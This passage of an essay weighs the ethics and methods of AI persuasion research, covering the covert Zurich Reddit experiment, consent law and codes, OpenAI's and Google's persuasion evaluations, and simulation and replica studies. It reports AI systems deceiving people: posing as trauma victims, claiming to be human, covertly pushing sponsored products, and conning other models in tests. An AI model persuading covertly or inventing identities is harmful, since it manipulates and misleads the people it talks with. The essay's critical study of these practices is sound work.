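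The outcome supports part of each argument. The researchers lost their publication, which is a deterrent, but the headline result still circulates without the data needed to check it. Horizons, for example, introduces its interview with Hurst by repeating that the AI was three to six times more successful than humans, a comparison that the design cannot support. Full publication would at least have let other researchers examine the deleted posts, the comparison with humans and the conflicting totals. Access to anonymised data would let independent researchers do the same without giving the original team a paper, but it would require keeping data that some users want deleted.

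Citing the results is a separate question from publishing them. The abstract names no authors, so a citation does little for anyone's career, and describing the experiment's flaws may do more good than leaving the claim unchallenged. Jaidka and Ahmed defend their analysis of the AI comments on similar grounds, arguing that ignoring such episodes does not reduce the risk. They say their work needed no ethics review because the comments are public, machine-written, and contain no personally identifying information. That is mostly convincing, although the comments answer real people and sometimes quote them.

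The Coalition asks journals, peer reviewers and ethics boards to be especially vigilant. Since the Zurich committee could only advise and the university said it could not block publication, a journal might have been the first institution able to say no. But a blanket refusal to publish could leave participants uninformed when researchers tie debriefing to publication. *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (2026) describes giving awards to Reddit users, without their consent, from accounts presented as either bots or humans. The researchers call the deception mild, and it was far milder than inventing a rape victim. They consider it unviable to message participants individually and plan to reveal the experiment in a public Reddit post once the study is published. Under that plan, the users will never be told if no journal accepts the study.

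## The rules on consent and deception

The Zurich committee could advise the researchers but not stop them. Another committee might have had to refuse approval, depending on its rules, which vary by country, source of funding and profession. The American federal rules did not bind researchers in Zurich, but they contain an explicit test for running a study without consent, which is a good way to judge the experiment.

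### When American researchers may go without consent

Researchers call the US federal rules the Common Rule because many agencies share them. *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021) contains the Department of Health and Human Services' version. It covers research that a federal agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates, including research abroad. A Swiss study without US federal support falls outside it.

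Under the rule, a study involves human subjects if researchers obtain information about living people by communicating with them or manipulating their surroundings. Replying to someone's post and recording whether they award a delta clearly meets this definition.

Researchers must normally obtain consent before they start. They have to explain the study's purpose, its procedures, its foreseeable risks and people's freedom to leave, along with anything else a reasonable person would want to know before deciding. A review board can waive consent, but only if it finds and documents that all of these conditions hold:

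- The research involves no more than minimal risk to the participants.
- The researchers could not practicably carry it out without the waiver.
- If they use identifiable private information, they could not practicably do the research with information that doesn't identify people.
- The waiver will not adversely affect the participants' rights and welfare.
- Whenever appropriate, participants will receive further relevant information afterwards.

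A study poses minimal risk when the harm or discomfort researchers anticipate is no more likely or severe than what people ordinarily encounter in daily life or in routine physical or psychological tests.

The board can approve a study, demand changes or reject it, and the institution's officials cannot approve a study that the board has not approved. Researchers need the board's agreement before they change an approved study, unless the change is needed to remove an immediate hazard. At an American university under these rules, the Zurich team could not have switched to personalised replies without the board's agreement.

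### The exemption for harmless interventions

The Common Rule exempts "benign behavioral interventions" from full review. These are brief, painless and harmless, and the researcher has no reason to think participants will find them offensive or embarrassing. The exemption has privacy conditions and covers only adults, and researchers can't be sure that everyone on an anonymous forum is an adult. Participants must agree in advance to take part, and also to being misled if the researchers plan to mislead them about the nature or purpose of the study.

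Guidance published by HHS (2017) includes a federal advisory committee's examples of studies that do and do not qualify for the exemption. In one that qualifies, restaurant customers agree to join a study, knowing that they will learn some details only at the end, and the researchers vary whether the restaurant suggests a service charge. A simulated dating app on which a member of the research team rejects every student does not qualify, even though the students agreed to some deception, because many would feel humiliated. Secretly changing the timing of a pedestrian crossing and filming the people who use it does not qualify either, because they never agreed to take part.

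The Zurich experiment resembles the one at the crossing, and the exemption could not have covered it, however mild the replies were. Many survey experiments on AI persuasion fit the exemption much better, since participants know they are in a study and the conversation takes minutes. A study like that of Chen and colleagues, whose chatbot sometimes claimed to be human, would qualify only if participants had agreed beforehand to be misled.

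The guidance limits the intervention to a few hours on a single day. It excludes a study that plays music in nursing homes every night for two weeks, although the music is harmless. By the same reasoning, a study of repeated chatbot conversations over several months would need review.

The exemption also does not cover interventions likely to have a "significant adverse lasting impact". The effects of persuasion may last, but a changed opinion is not necessarily a harm. It is harder to call the intervention benign when the chatbot persuades people with false claims, as it often did in the most persuasive conversations of 2025.

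### The waiver test applied to Zurich

Reviewers would probably disagree most about whether the experiment posed only minimal risk. The case for the experiment is that the AI exposed people to nothing unusual, since they had asked strangers to attack their opinions, and strangers on the internet are often rude, mistaken or lying. That argument is good for generic replies that stick to the subject but poor for those in which the AI posed as a rape victim or a trauma counsellor. Hurst told Horizons that people do not share traumatic events in their everyday lives. Some do on anonymous forums, but a user who responds to an invented trauma by describing a real one has confided in a machine run by researchers.

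Because risk is defined by comparison with daily life, the same experiment with covert AI accounts looks less risky as such accounts become more common. A board could resist this by asking what people would accept, but the definition refers to what they encounter.

The researchers had a stronger case that seeking consent was impracticable, because forum users who knew about the experiment would have started looking for bots. In 2013 the same federal committee proposed clearer wording for this condition, under which a board could waive consent if asking for it would change people's behaviour and so bias the conclusions. The board could consider cost and convenience only once it was satisfied that the waiver did no ethical or scientific damage. HHS still has the proposal on its website. The current rule does not include this explanation, but it is a sensible reading of "practicably".

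A stricter reviewer could ask whether the researchers needed this experiment to answer their question. The researchers could instead have recruited users willing to receive unmarked AI replies at some point in the following months, though the volunteers would not have been typical of the forum.

Leaving out the moderators is not justified under either reading. Under the Common Rule, researchers do not need a community's permission, but review boards are expected to be sensitive to community attitudes and can require changes to a study. A board could have made the moderators' permission a condition of approval.

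The condition on private information applies only if the researchers used any. The rule counts information as private if people can reasonably expect that nobody is observing them, or that what they provided will not be made public. Reddit comments don't fit that description. A guess at a user's ethnicity or politics based on 100 comments is a borderline case, because the user published the comments but not what was inferred from them. If the condition applies, it matters whether the study needed information that identified users. The software needed usernames to collect the comments and post the replies, but the researchers could have removed them from the data they analysed.

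The condition on rights and welfare is harder to interpret. Every waiver takes away the choice of whether to take part, so if losing that choice were enough to fail the condition, no waiver would pass. (The wording proposed in 2013 omits the condition.) A reasonable interpretation is that the waiver must not take away some other protection people were relying on. Users of r/changemyview were protected by a rule against undisclosed AI, and the experiment took that protection away. Even if a forum rule creates an expectation and not a right, as a lenient reviewer might argue, the condition also covers welfare, and users who valued the forum as a place to talk with humans had an interest in the rule being kept.

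To their credit, the researchers always planned to tell users about the experiment afterwards. The Common Rule sets no deadline for doing so and does not require researchers to let people withdraw their data. A board could have accepted an announcement on the forum or required a private message to each poster, which was possible because the researchers knew whom they had answered.

Apart from the waiver, a board may approve research only if sound design minimises the risk and the knowledge is important enough to justify the risk that remains. These conditions would have given the board a reason to ask for the control group that the experiment lacked.

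I expect many boards would accept a version with generic replies, no invented identities, the moderators' permission and prompt debriefing. The experiment as run should have failed the minimal-risk requirement because of the invented identities, and probably the welfare requirement too. Even a careful board might have overlooked the damage to the forum as a whole, since these approval criteria concern risks to participants. Under the same criteria, boards should not count the long-range effects of applying the findings, such as the chance that a propagandist will use them.

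### What the professional codes add

The American Psychological Association's code is stricter about deception than the Common Rule. Psychologists may deceive participants only if the study's likely value justifies it and no effective alternative is feasible. They may never deceive people about research they can reasonably expect to cause severe emotional distress. They must explain the deception as early as feasible, and no later than the end of data collection, and let participants withdraw their data. The Zurich researchers missed that deadline by more than a month.

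The code also requires psychologists to take reasonable steps to correct any misconceptions they know participants have. This is difficult after a persuasion experiment, because a user who learns that the shelter worker was a machine has reason to discard the testimony but may keep the opinion it helped to form.

Political scientists have looser guidance that addresses the problems of field experiments more directly. *Principles and Guidance for Human Subjects Research*, which the American Political Science Association (APSA) adopted in April 2020, treats covert research as deception even if the researchers never state anything false. The other forms of deception it lists include misleading people about who the researchers are, what they are doing and why, and giving people false information about the world. The Zurich team hid who they were and what they were doing, and their AI gave readers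 false information about the world by inventing experiences.

APSA accepts that researchers may sometimes proceed without consent, for example when risk is minimal and people would behave differently if they knew about the study. But it considers consent especially important when people would plausibly refuse. This counts against the Zurich researchers, who had good reason to expect a refusal.

The guidance gives an example close to AI persuasion, in which researchers reproduce campaign advertisements on Facebook without seeking consent. APSA considers the risk minimal if the advertisements resemble what people normally see, contain nothing false or misleading, and do not run on a scale that could alter an election. An AI that argued honestly under its own name might meet that standard, but one that falsely claimed to have worked in a women's shelter would not.

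The risk also depends on the political setting. The experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues measured whether people signed a petition when invited. Such an invitation carries little risk in a democracy that protects political rights, but APSA warns that signatories could face reprisals under an authoritarian government.

APSA does not intend its principles as binding rules or as grounds for sanctions, but researchers who depart from them should explain why when they publish. Researchers also remain responsible for the ethics of a study after a review board approves it, so approval would not have relieved the Zurich team of that responsibility.

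The Coalition for Independent Technology Research refers researchers to the Association of Internet Researchers' *Internet Research: Ethical Guidelines 3.0*. Those guidelines consist mostly of questions for researchers to work through at each stage of a project, with no equivalent of the five-part waiver test. One question is what the people in an online space expect, which was not hard to answer for a forum that had written its expectations down.

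### Swiss law, personal data and AI

Switzerland's Human Research Act covers research on human diseases and on the structure and function of the human body, so an experiment on political opinions normally falls outside it. The Zurich committee could therefore only advise, whereas the cantonal commissions that review medical research can refuse permission.

Data protection law applies more widely. Swiss law treats political views and ethnic origin as sensitive data, but which law applies depends on who was responsible. The university is a cantonal institution subject to cantonal law, while private individuals come under the federal act. This helps explain why the data protection commissioner first had to determine who was responsible.

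The EU's General Data Protection Regulation can also apply to organisations outside the EU that monitor the behaviour of people inside it. It forbids processing data that reveals political opinions or ethnic origin unless an exception applies. The exceptions include explicit consent, information people have clearly made public themselves, and research under a law that provides safeguards. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that the protection extends to information from which someone can infer a sensitive trait. Researchers who profile forum users therefore cannot assume they may use public comments for any purpose.

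A platform's terms are a contract. Breaking them can get researchers banned or sued, but it does not automatically make a study unethical. APSA endorses a Canadian policy that lets researchers study an organisation critically without its permission, since an organisation with something to hide would refuse. The researchers may still need permission from the individuals they deal with. Breaking Reddit's terms to investigate Reddit would be easier to defend than breaking a volunteer community's rules to experiment on its members.

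The EU's AI Act also requires providers of systems that interact directly with people to design them so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious. The Act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for this duty, well after the Zurich experiment ended. The Act exempts systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. A bot built for a single university experiment might qualify, though this is debatable if it runs on a commercial model. A separate exemption for testing before a product's release does not cover tests in real-world conditions.

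If the research exemption applies, a university could be free to run an undisclosed bot even where a company would be barred from doing so. The researchers would then depend on ethics committees, rather than the AI Act, for guidance on whether to run one.

### Whether researchers need to deceive

Swissinfo cites misinformation researchers Gillian Murphy and Ciara Greene, who argue that some studies in their field would be impossible without deception, because people become suspicious when they know they may see something misleading. A common solution is to describe a study of fake news as a study of news consumption in general. Participants then agree to take part in a study without knowing exactly what the researchers are investigating.

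In an AI persuasion experiment, researchers can hide from participants that they are in a study, that the persuader is an AI, or that its messages are meant to persuade. The evidence on how each kind of concealment affects the results is uneven.

Hiding the use of AI seems to matter least when people have already agreed to read the message. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2026), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy. They told some that an AI had written it, told others that a human expert had, and gave the rest no label. The messages moved opinions by an average of 9.7 percentage points, and the labels made no detectable difference, although nearly 95% of the people who saw one believed it. Similarly, Chen and colleagues found that their chatbot was no more persuasive when it claimed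 to be human.

Disclosing the intention to persuade, by contrast, reduced persuasion in the experiment described earlier. Researchers who want to study how a hidden agenda works may therefore have to conceal one from participants.

In a field experiment reported in *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company to a sales call from a human or a voice chatbot. The chatbot sold as much as proficient human workers when it did not say it was a chatbot. When it said so at the start of the call, purchases fell by almost 80%.

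The two results are compatible. Survey participants have agreed to read the message whatever its label, but customers can cut a call short, and they were curt with a chatbot that had identified itself. A label may barely change the effect on people who stay but greatly reduce how many stay. Buying a financial product is also a bigger step than moving a slider, and the 2019 chatbot was far more primitive than today's.

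Researchers can use labelled AI accounts to measure how well a chatbot openly identified as AI persuades people in ordinary life, but such accounts are a poor way to measure the effect of a covert campaign. Whether measuring that effect justifies deceiving people is an ethical question that depends partly on how much researchers would learn from the experiment.

### The Facebook experiment

The best-known precedent for Zurich is a Facebook experiment that also changed what people read online without telling them. For a week in January 2012, Facebook altered the News Feeds of 689,003 users to test whether emotions spread between people through text. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock published the results in *PNAS* in 2014 as *Experimental Evidence of Massive-Scale Emotional Contagion Through Social Networks*.

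Software omitted some posts containing positive words from some users' feeds and some posts containing negative words from others'. Each such post had between a 10% and a 90% chance of being omitted each time the feed was viewed, depending on the user. For control groups, the software omitted a similar share of posts at random, so the comparison separated the effect of emotional content from the effect of seeing fewer posts.

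People who saw fewer positive posts then used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts, and slightly more negative ones. The largest effect in the study was about 0.02 standard deviations, which only a very large sample could detect. The outcome measured was word choice, which may not reflect how anyone felt.

The small average effect supports the argument that the risk was minimal, but it doesn't show what happened to the few users who were already in distress. The lack of debriefing was a more obvious problem. Facebook could have messaged every participant, yet users learned about the study from its publication, more than two years after the experiment.

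The paper claimed that users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's data use policy when they opened their accounts. Such a policy does not describe a particular experiment or its risks and offers no way to decline, so accepting it falls well short of informed consent under the Common Rule.

Kramer worked at Facebook, and the other two had worked on the study at Cornell University. Cornell's review board decided that the project fell outside its programme because Facebook had conducted the experiment for its own purposes. The paper nevertheless credits all three with designing the research. The journal then published an expression of concern, which warns readers but does not retract the paper. It accepted that a private company did not have to follow the Common Rule, but was concerned that Facebook might not have fully respected the principles of obtaining informed consent and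 letting participants opt out. According to Swissinfo, Facebook defended the experiment as important but later admitted that it had gone about it the wrong way.

### What companies may do without review

Whether the Common Rule applied in the Facebook case depended on who ran the experiment. The rule covers research with federal involvement, and it defines research as work meant to contribute to generalisable knowledge. A company that tests two sales pitches on its customers normally meets neither condition. A campaign could have run the Zurich bots on r/changemyview without asking any ethics committee, though it would still have broken the forum's rules and might have broken data protection law.

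Universities accept limits on studying people that advertisers do not, partly in return for the public money and public trust they use. The difference is still odd from the user's point of view, because the same message carries the same risk whoever sends it, but only the academic has to explain it afterwards.

Researchers can use this gap to avoid review by letting a company do the part that would need consent. APSA's principles are meant to prevent this. They allow political scientists to study what a party or government does anyway, but working with such a partner does not relieve researchers of all responsibility. An organisation that researchers create and fund to carry out their experiment does not count as a partner. Under these principles, academics who helped design Facebook's experiment could not have treated its ethics as the company's responsibility alone.

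The Coalition thinks companies are probably already running many more unethical experiments with generative AI, under less oversight than scientists face. It gives no count, and one would be hard to produce without disclosure. It asks regulators and technology companies to make experiments on the public transparent, whoever conducts them, and does not ask for looser rules for universities. It cites a Minnesota law, the Prohibiting Social Media Manipulation Act, as a model. Disclosing experiments afterwards would not give people a choice about taking part, but it would let outsiders learn from experiments that companies now keep private.

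### What the public accepts

Researchers can ask people what they would mind in an experiment, which review boards otherwise have to guess. In *Subjects and Scholars’ Views on the Ethics of Political Science Field Experiments*, Desposato (2018) described two hypothetical field experiments to members of the public and to scholars, and randomly varied the details to see which ones people objected to. Both groups reacted badly to deception and to a lack of consent, especially when it was unclear whether the research had good aims. In some cases, half of the respondents said they would rather not be in a typical field experiment without their consent.

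A large share did not express this preference, so the survey does not show that the public rejects all such experiments. It also predates today's chatbots, and people may object more or less to an experiment they have been in than to one described in a questionnaire. But when up to half of people would rather not take part, researchers have little basis for presuming consent.

Desposato's method could also help with individual studies. APSA suggests asking a small, representative sample of participants to assess a deceptive study when researchers cannot seek consent from everyone. Before posting anything, the Zurich team could have described its plan, including the invented identities, to a few hundred Reddit users from outside the forum. If those users had objected, the team could have changed or cancelled the experiment, though their approval would not have counted as consent from anyone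 else.

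## Archives, replica platforms and simulated people

Researchers can approximate a natural setting without unwitting participants in three ways, each of which leaves out a different part of that setting. They can reuse debates that have already taken place, build an imitation website for volunteers, or have a language model play the person being persuaded.

### OpenAI's test on archived debates

While the Zurich researchers were posting on r/changemyview, OpenAI was testing its models on the forum's old debates. OpenAI's *o3-mini system card*, the safety report for a model released in early 2025, describes the procedure. OpenAI collected posts from the forum and users' replies to them, then had its models answer the same posts. Human evaluators read a post with one reply, from either a person or a model, and scored the reply's persuasiveness from 1 to 5. OpenAI gathered 3,000 scores.

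OpenAI converted the scores into a percentile, which is the probability that a randomly chosen model reply scored higher than a randomly chosen human one. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, reached the 38th percentile and o1-mini the 77th, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI: Our models are more persuasive than 82% of Reddit users*. GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini all scored between the 80th and 90th. OpenAI reserved the phrase "clear superhuman performance" for scores well above the 95th percentile.

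The Ars Technica headline is a misreading of OpenAI's test, which compared replies rather than users. The Zurich percentiles ranked users by how often they won deltas, so OpenAI's 80th to 90th percentile is not comparable to Zurich's 99th.

A percentile also hides how persuasive anything was. If every human reply scored 2 and every model reply scored 3, the model would reach the 100th percentile without a single reply above the middle of the scale. There is a ceiling too. If one human reply in ten already scores 5, no model can outscore more than 90% of them, however good it is. (Ties must be common on a five-point scale, and OpenAI does not explain how it counted them.)

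Which human replies OpenAI used matters even more. OpenAI calls them "persuasive" but doesn't say whether they had won deltas. In the Zurich data, only 2.7% of human comments won one, so a model that beats most ordinary replies is mainly beating replies that changed nobody's mind. Beating most of the replies that won deltas would be far more impressive.

The forum's moderators cited OpenAI's test as the ethical way to do this kind of research, and they have a good case, since nobody on the forum argued with a machine or confided in an invented trauma victim. But the Zurich team wanted to know whether AI changes a poster's mind, while OpenAI measured whether a third person finds a reply persuasive. The poster never sees the model's reply, so cannot award it a delta. As Chen and colleagues objected, such judgements are a poor guide to real persuasion.

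OpenAI could have checked this with data it already had, by testing whether the human replies its raters scored highly were the ones that had won deltas. It reports no such check. A strong correlation would make such ratings an inexpensive and harmless substitute for some live experiments, though raters who can pick out winning human replies might still overrate fluent machine-written ones.

OpenAI's other test with human raters had no human baseline. People read two short political messages by different models, as if on social media, and picked the more persuasive one. They preferred o1 to GPT-4o 53.3% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

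### How persuasion left OpenAI's framework

These scores used to affect whether OpenAI could release a model. In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, OpenAI listed persuasion as one of four risks to track, alongside cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. It graded each risk from low to critical. As OpenAI (2024) explained when it released o1, it could deploy only models that scored medium or below with safeguards in place. It rated o3-mini medium for persuasion because the model wrote about as persuasively as people do but did not outperform the best human writers.

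The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) dropped persuasion from its tracked risks. The framework covers only severe harm, defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A tracked risk must also be plausible, measurable, new compared with what people could do with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI writes that persuasion does not fit these criteria but does not specify which ones it fails. A slow shift in public opinion, even a large one, would be unlikely to meet the last criterion.

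Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would stop assessing models for persuasion before release. The company would instead restrict their use in political campaigns and lobbying, and monitor how people used them. OpenAI says that it still studies its models' persuasive abilities, and that many of the problems need solutions from society as a whole.

*OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary posted on the forum LessWrong, objects that OpenAI treats persuasion as a mundane and reversible problem when it may not stay one. Experiments so far partly support OpenAI's view, since most of the effect of a single conversation fades within months. That is a reasonable argument against letting a persuasion score block a release, but it doesn't justify skipping tests before release, because a company that stops measuring will be late to notice if the next model is different.

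### A replica bookshop

A replica, unlike an archive, can record choices that people make in response to the AI. The best recent example is *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, in which 2,012 American e-book readers browsed a catalogue of 5,495 real Kindle titles and picked one to receive. Software had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored.

Some participants used an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored books near the top. Others talked with a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models. The chatbot either only displayed the sponsored books first or was instructed to persuade people to choose them. The last column of the table shows what share of the books each participant named as promoted were actually sponsored, averaged across participants. Participants who noticed no promotion count as zero.

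| Version of the shop | Chose a sponsored book | Spotted the promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Search page | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade subtly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Random choice would have given 20%, so putting the shop inside a chat window had very little effect by itself. The instruction to persuade added 34.4 percentage points. By Jun and Lee's persuasion rate, (0.612 − 0.268) / (1 − 0.268), it persuaded 47% of the people who would otherwise have chosen an unsponsored book.

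The chatbots did much of this by playing down the books that were not sponsored. They described sponsored books in 67 more words on average, and gave the others caveats and a flat sentence or two. Users were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot played down the others more. The models chose their own tactics, so this correlation does not prove that playing down the other books worked.

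It remains uncertain whether labels reduce persuasion. The 5.7-point fall with a label was not statistically significant, but the standard errors allow for anything from a fall of about 12 points, which would make labels worth having, to a rise of 1. Participants were also not randomly assigned to the labelled or unlabelled version, because the two were tested in separate studies in January and February 2026. The resulting bias is probably small, since both studies recruited participants in the same way.

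The replica's biggest omission is that customers don't spend their own money. After choosing a book, participants could swap it for a dollar, and between 61% and 70% of them did, although the average book in the catalogue cost $7.40. Most people were therefore choosing between things they valued at less than a dollar, and people who care so little about a choice are presumably easy to steer. The researchers point out that people who had met a persuasive chatbot kept their book as often as everyone else, and interpret this as genuine conviction. This suggests that the chatbot wasn't pushing people into books they disliked, but not that it could sell them something as expensive as a mortgage.

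The debriefing doubled as a measurement. Once participants learned which books the shop had promoted, they could reconsider the dollar, and the share who kept their book fell by about 5 points in all three persuasion groups, compared with a statistically insignificant 1.2 points in the search group. The study could hide the sponsorship without hiding the experiment because its participants had told the recruitment site Prolific beforehand that they would join studies involving deception. (They were also misled by accident. The researchers found out after collecting the data that they couldn't deliver e-books, and paid everyone who had kept a book its retail price instead.)

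A replica of r/changemyview could use the same arrangement. Volunteers would know that some replies may come from an AI, and a random share of posts would receive only human replies, as a control group. The replica would still lack the reputations and long acquaintance that make people care what other members think of them. A visit to the replica bookshop lasted only about 11 minutes, including the questionnaires.

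### Models that play the persuadee

In two of OpenAI's tests for o3-mini, the target of persuasion was another language model. In MakeMePay, one model plays a con artist and GPT-4o plays its mark. GPT-4o is told that it has just received $100 and should use it rationally. In 1,000 conversations, the version of o3-mini without safety measures obtained a payment 79% of the time but only 9% of the money, or about $11 per successful con. In MakeMeSay, a model tries to get GPT-4o to say a secret codeword without GPT-4o working out what it is. The same version of o3-mini succeeded 73% of the time.

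These tests let a developer run a thousand attempted frauds in an afternoon without taking anyone's money, whereas no ethics committee would approve an experiment that put people's real savings at risk. However, the scores mix ability with willingness, because safety training can lower a model's score without making it any less capable of fraud when someone gets around the training.

The larger problem is that GPT-4o loses nothing by giving away $10, and OpenAI reports no comparison with how people behave in the same position. Akbulut and colleagues argue that manipulation succeeds only when a person changes their view, so a test with simulated users is only as good as the simulation. They make a similar criticism of benchmarks that examine a model's output without anyone to persuade. Their own results support this second criticism, because the number of manipulative techniques did little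 to predict persuasion.

Hackenburg and colleagues ran something close to a proper check, though for another purpose. They used a reward model to predict which replies would change minds, and choosing replies by its predictions made open-source models more persuasive to new participants, so the predictions contained some information about how humans respond. The gain was much smaller for the leading commercial models, perhaps because their drafts were all about equally good, but developers most need a reliable test for those models.

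Researchers who propose using simulated people could first test them by rerunning a finished experiment. The petition study, with its eight strategies, would be a demanding test because the strategy that changed the most opinions was not the one that produced the most signatures, and the simulation would have to predict both.

### Simulating a whole network

Researchers can also use simulation to study what happens when AI slightly alters what millions of people write to one another, a question too big for any experiment with recruits. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) had nine language models draft or improve social media posts on 13 contested topics. Tools like this are already in use, and LinkedIn offered one for more than two years. The researchers told the models to preserve the writer's meaning, and used software to score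 each post before and after on a scale from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour).

The models shifted the posts anyway, mostly in the same directions as one another, such as in favour of gun control and feminism and against atheism. A model's stated opinion only moderately predicted its edits (a correlation of 0.41), and on atheism the two went in opposite directions. The scoring software might score a change of tone as a change of opinion, as when an editor removes the insults from an angry post, but a reader could easily make the same mistake.

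To see where such nudges might lead, the researchers adapted a standard model of how opinions spread, named after Friedkin and Johnsen:

$$x_i(t+1) = \lambda_i\, x_i(0) + (1-\lambda_i)\sum_j W_{ij}\, f(x_j(t))$$

Here $x_i(t)$ is person $i$'s opinion at step $t$, and $\lambda_i$ is their stubbornness, the weight they give to their initial opinion. The rest of the weight goes to other people's posts, with $W_{ij}$ measuring how much person $j$ influences person $i$. The function $f$ describes how the AI changes an opinion before anyone else reads it. The nudges compound because readers whose opinions have shifted slightly write posts that reflect the shift, and the AI then edits those posts too.

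For a simple case the researchers work out the total. Suppose that everyone is equally stubborn and influence is evenly balanced, and that the AI moves each post a fraction $1-m$ of the way towards some fixed position. Average opinion then ends up shifting by the bias of a single round of editing multiplied by

$$\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda+(1-\lambda)(1-m)}$$

The multiplier depends heavily on how much weight people give to their original opinion. If the AI moves posts a tenth of the way ($m = 0.9$), the multiplier is 0.7 / 0.37, or 1.9, when that weight is 30%, and 4.7 when it is 10%.

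The researchers then ran the model on a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users and 1.7 million follower links. When 60% of users let the AI edit their posts, average opinion on abortion shifted by up to 8.9 times the bias of a single round. That figure is the highest across a range of assumed populations, not an estimate for a real one, and the shift can still be small if the single-round bias is very small. Only the network and the AI's edits came from data. The researchers drew users' stubbornness and starting opinions at random, whereas real users tend to follow people who agree with them.

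Tsirtsis and colleagues cite experiments and real-world data that support the original Friedkin-Johnsen model. Their extension has no such support yet, because no human read the edited posts. They call for a large user study on an online platform. The Oxford Internet Institute, where most of the team work, announced that small changes in individual posts "can influence public opinion over time". The simulation shows that these changes would have that effect if people responded to edited posts as the extended model assumes.

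The same paper contains a test that needs fewer assumptions. X has published the instructions behind its "Explain this post" button, which asks the chatbot Grok for background on a post. The researchers used them to recreate the feature and gave it 78 posts about abortion, half pro-choice and half pro-life. Only 35% of Grok's claims about the pro-choice posts supported the post's position, compared with most of its claims about the pro-life posts. By removing X's four guidelines one at a time, the researchers traced the imbalance to the one telling Grok to challenge mainstream narratives. This is good evidence that one line of instructions can tilt what a platform's AI writes, at least for posts from 2016 on one topic, but it doesn't show whether the tilt persuades anyone.

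### What safety frameworks ask for

Five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to the capabilities that can trigger extra safeguards. The threshold covers models that someone could misuse to substantially and systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, according to the definition quoted in Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025).

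Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google assesses each new frontier model before its first external release. It sets an alert level below the danger threshold, so that a model should reach the alert level before it becomes dangerous. Google can still release a model that reaches the threshold if it judges that safeguards have made the remaining risk acceptable.

To assess manipulation, Google relies on the randomised studies with human participants that Akbulut and colleagues describe, not on archives or simulated persuadees. Google DeepMind (2026) still calls the threshold "exploratory", which is reasonable because the studies measure small harms to paid volunteers, while the threshold concerns large-scale harm, which also depends on exposure and carry-over. Human studies are also slow. The framework allows lighter checks for later versions of a model, including automated benchmarks,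 so Google may still test those versions without human participants.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but providers that sign it must always assess four risks, including harmful manipulation, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains. This applies even if a company's own framework leaves persuasion out. In the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), signatories also accept that they will often need methods at least as good as the state of the art, unless a simpler one can conclusively rule the risk out. Ratings of archived debates would be hard to defend under that standard when another developer has published randomised studies with more than 10,000 people.

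Even those studies cannot measure the kind of manipulation that European law forbids. Akbulut and colleagues point out that the AI Act bans manipulative techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. For ethical reasons, they limited their studies to low-level harm.

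## Field experiments with permission

Lenders already use AI to chase late payments, retailers use it to answer shoppers, and political campaigns use it to text voters. Researchers who work with such organisations can randomise who encounters the AI and measure what people then do in their own lives. They can also get permission from the participants or from a forum's moderators. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's effects on attitudes barely predict its effects on behaviour, so the most useful of these experiments measure actions such as repaying a debt, booking a vaccination or voting.

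### Volunteers who take the AI home

People can agree to a study in advance and then receive the treatment on their own phones, in their own time. For *News Customization with AI* (2025), Chopra, Haaland and colleagues built a news app that works this way. It used OpenAI's GPT-4o models to rewrite Associated Press reports in up to seven other versions, such as more liberal, more conservative, more positive or facts only. The underlying story stayed the same, and an automated check found 96.5% of the standard version's core facts in the rewrites.

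The researchers recruited Americans through Prolific and invited those who were interested in an AI news app to download it. Some users discovered after logging in that they could adjust the articles with sliders. Because nobody knew about the sliders beforehand, they could not affect who joined. The control group had no sliders. Each member received one of the eight versions throughout, chosen at random and unlabeled. Participants, who were paid to use the app for ten days, spent about four minutes a day on it.

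The sliders made people more satisfied with the news but had no detectable effect on political polarisation or factual knowledge, and both estimates were precise. When a facts-only version was available, users spent 46% of their time on it.

This null result is about the effect of offering people a choice, so it isn't evidence on whether slanted news persuades. A better test would compare opinions afterwards within the control group, where some people unknowingly read only liberal rewrites and others only conservative ones. That would show what ten days of hidden slant does to people who have agreed to a study. The effect would probably be small, since the slant was mostly in the wording and people read for about 40 minutes in total.

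Researchers can also use browser extensions to alter a website that people already use. *Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization* (Piccardi et al., 2025) describes an experiment with 1,256 volunteers who used X during the 2024 presidential campaign. For ten days, a language model identified posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility towards the other party, and the extension moved them up or down in each volunteer's feed. This changed volunteers' feelings about the other party by just over 2 points on a 100-point scale.

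The AI in that experiment sorted other people's posts and didn't argue with anyone. But an extension can also change the text of a post before the volunteer sees it. It could therefore test how people respond to posts that AI has edited, which Tsirtsis and colleagues had to assume in their simulation.

### Random invitations

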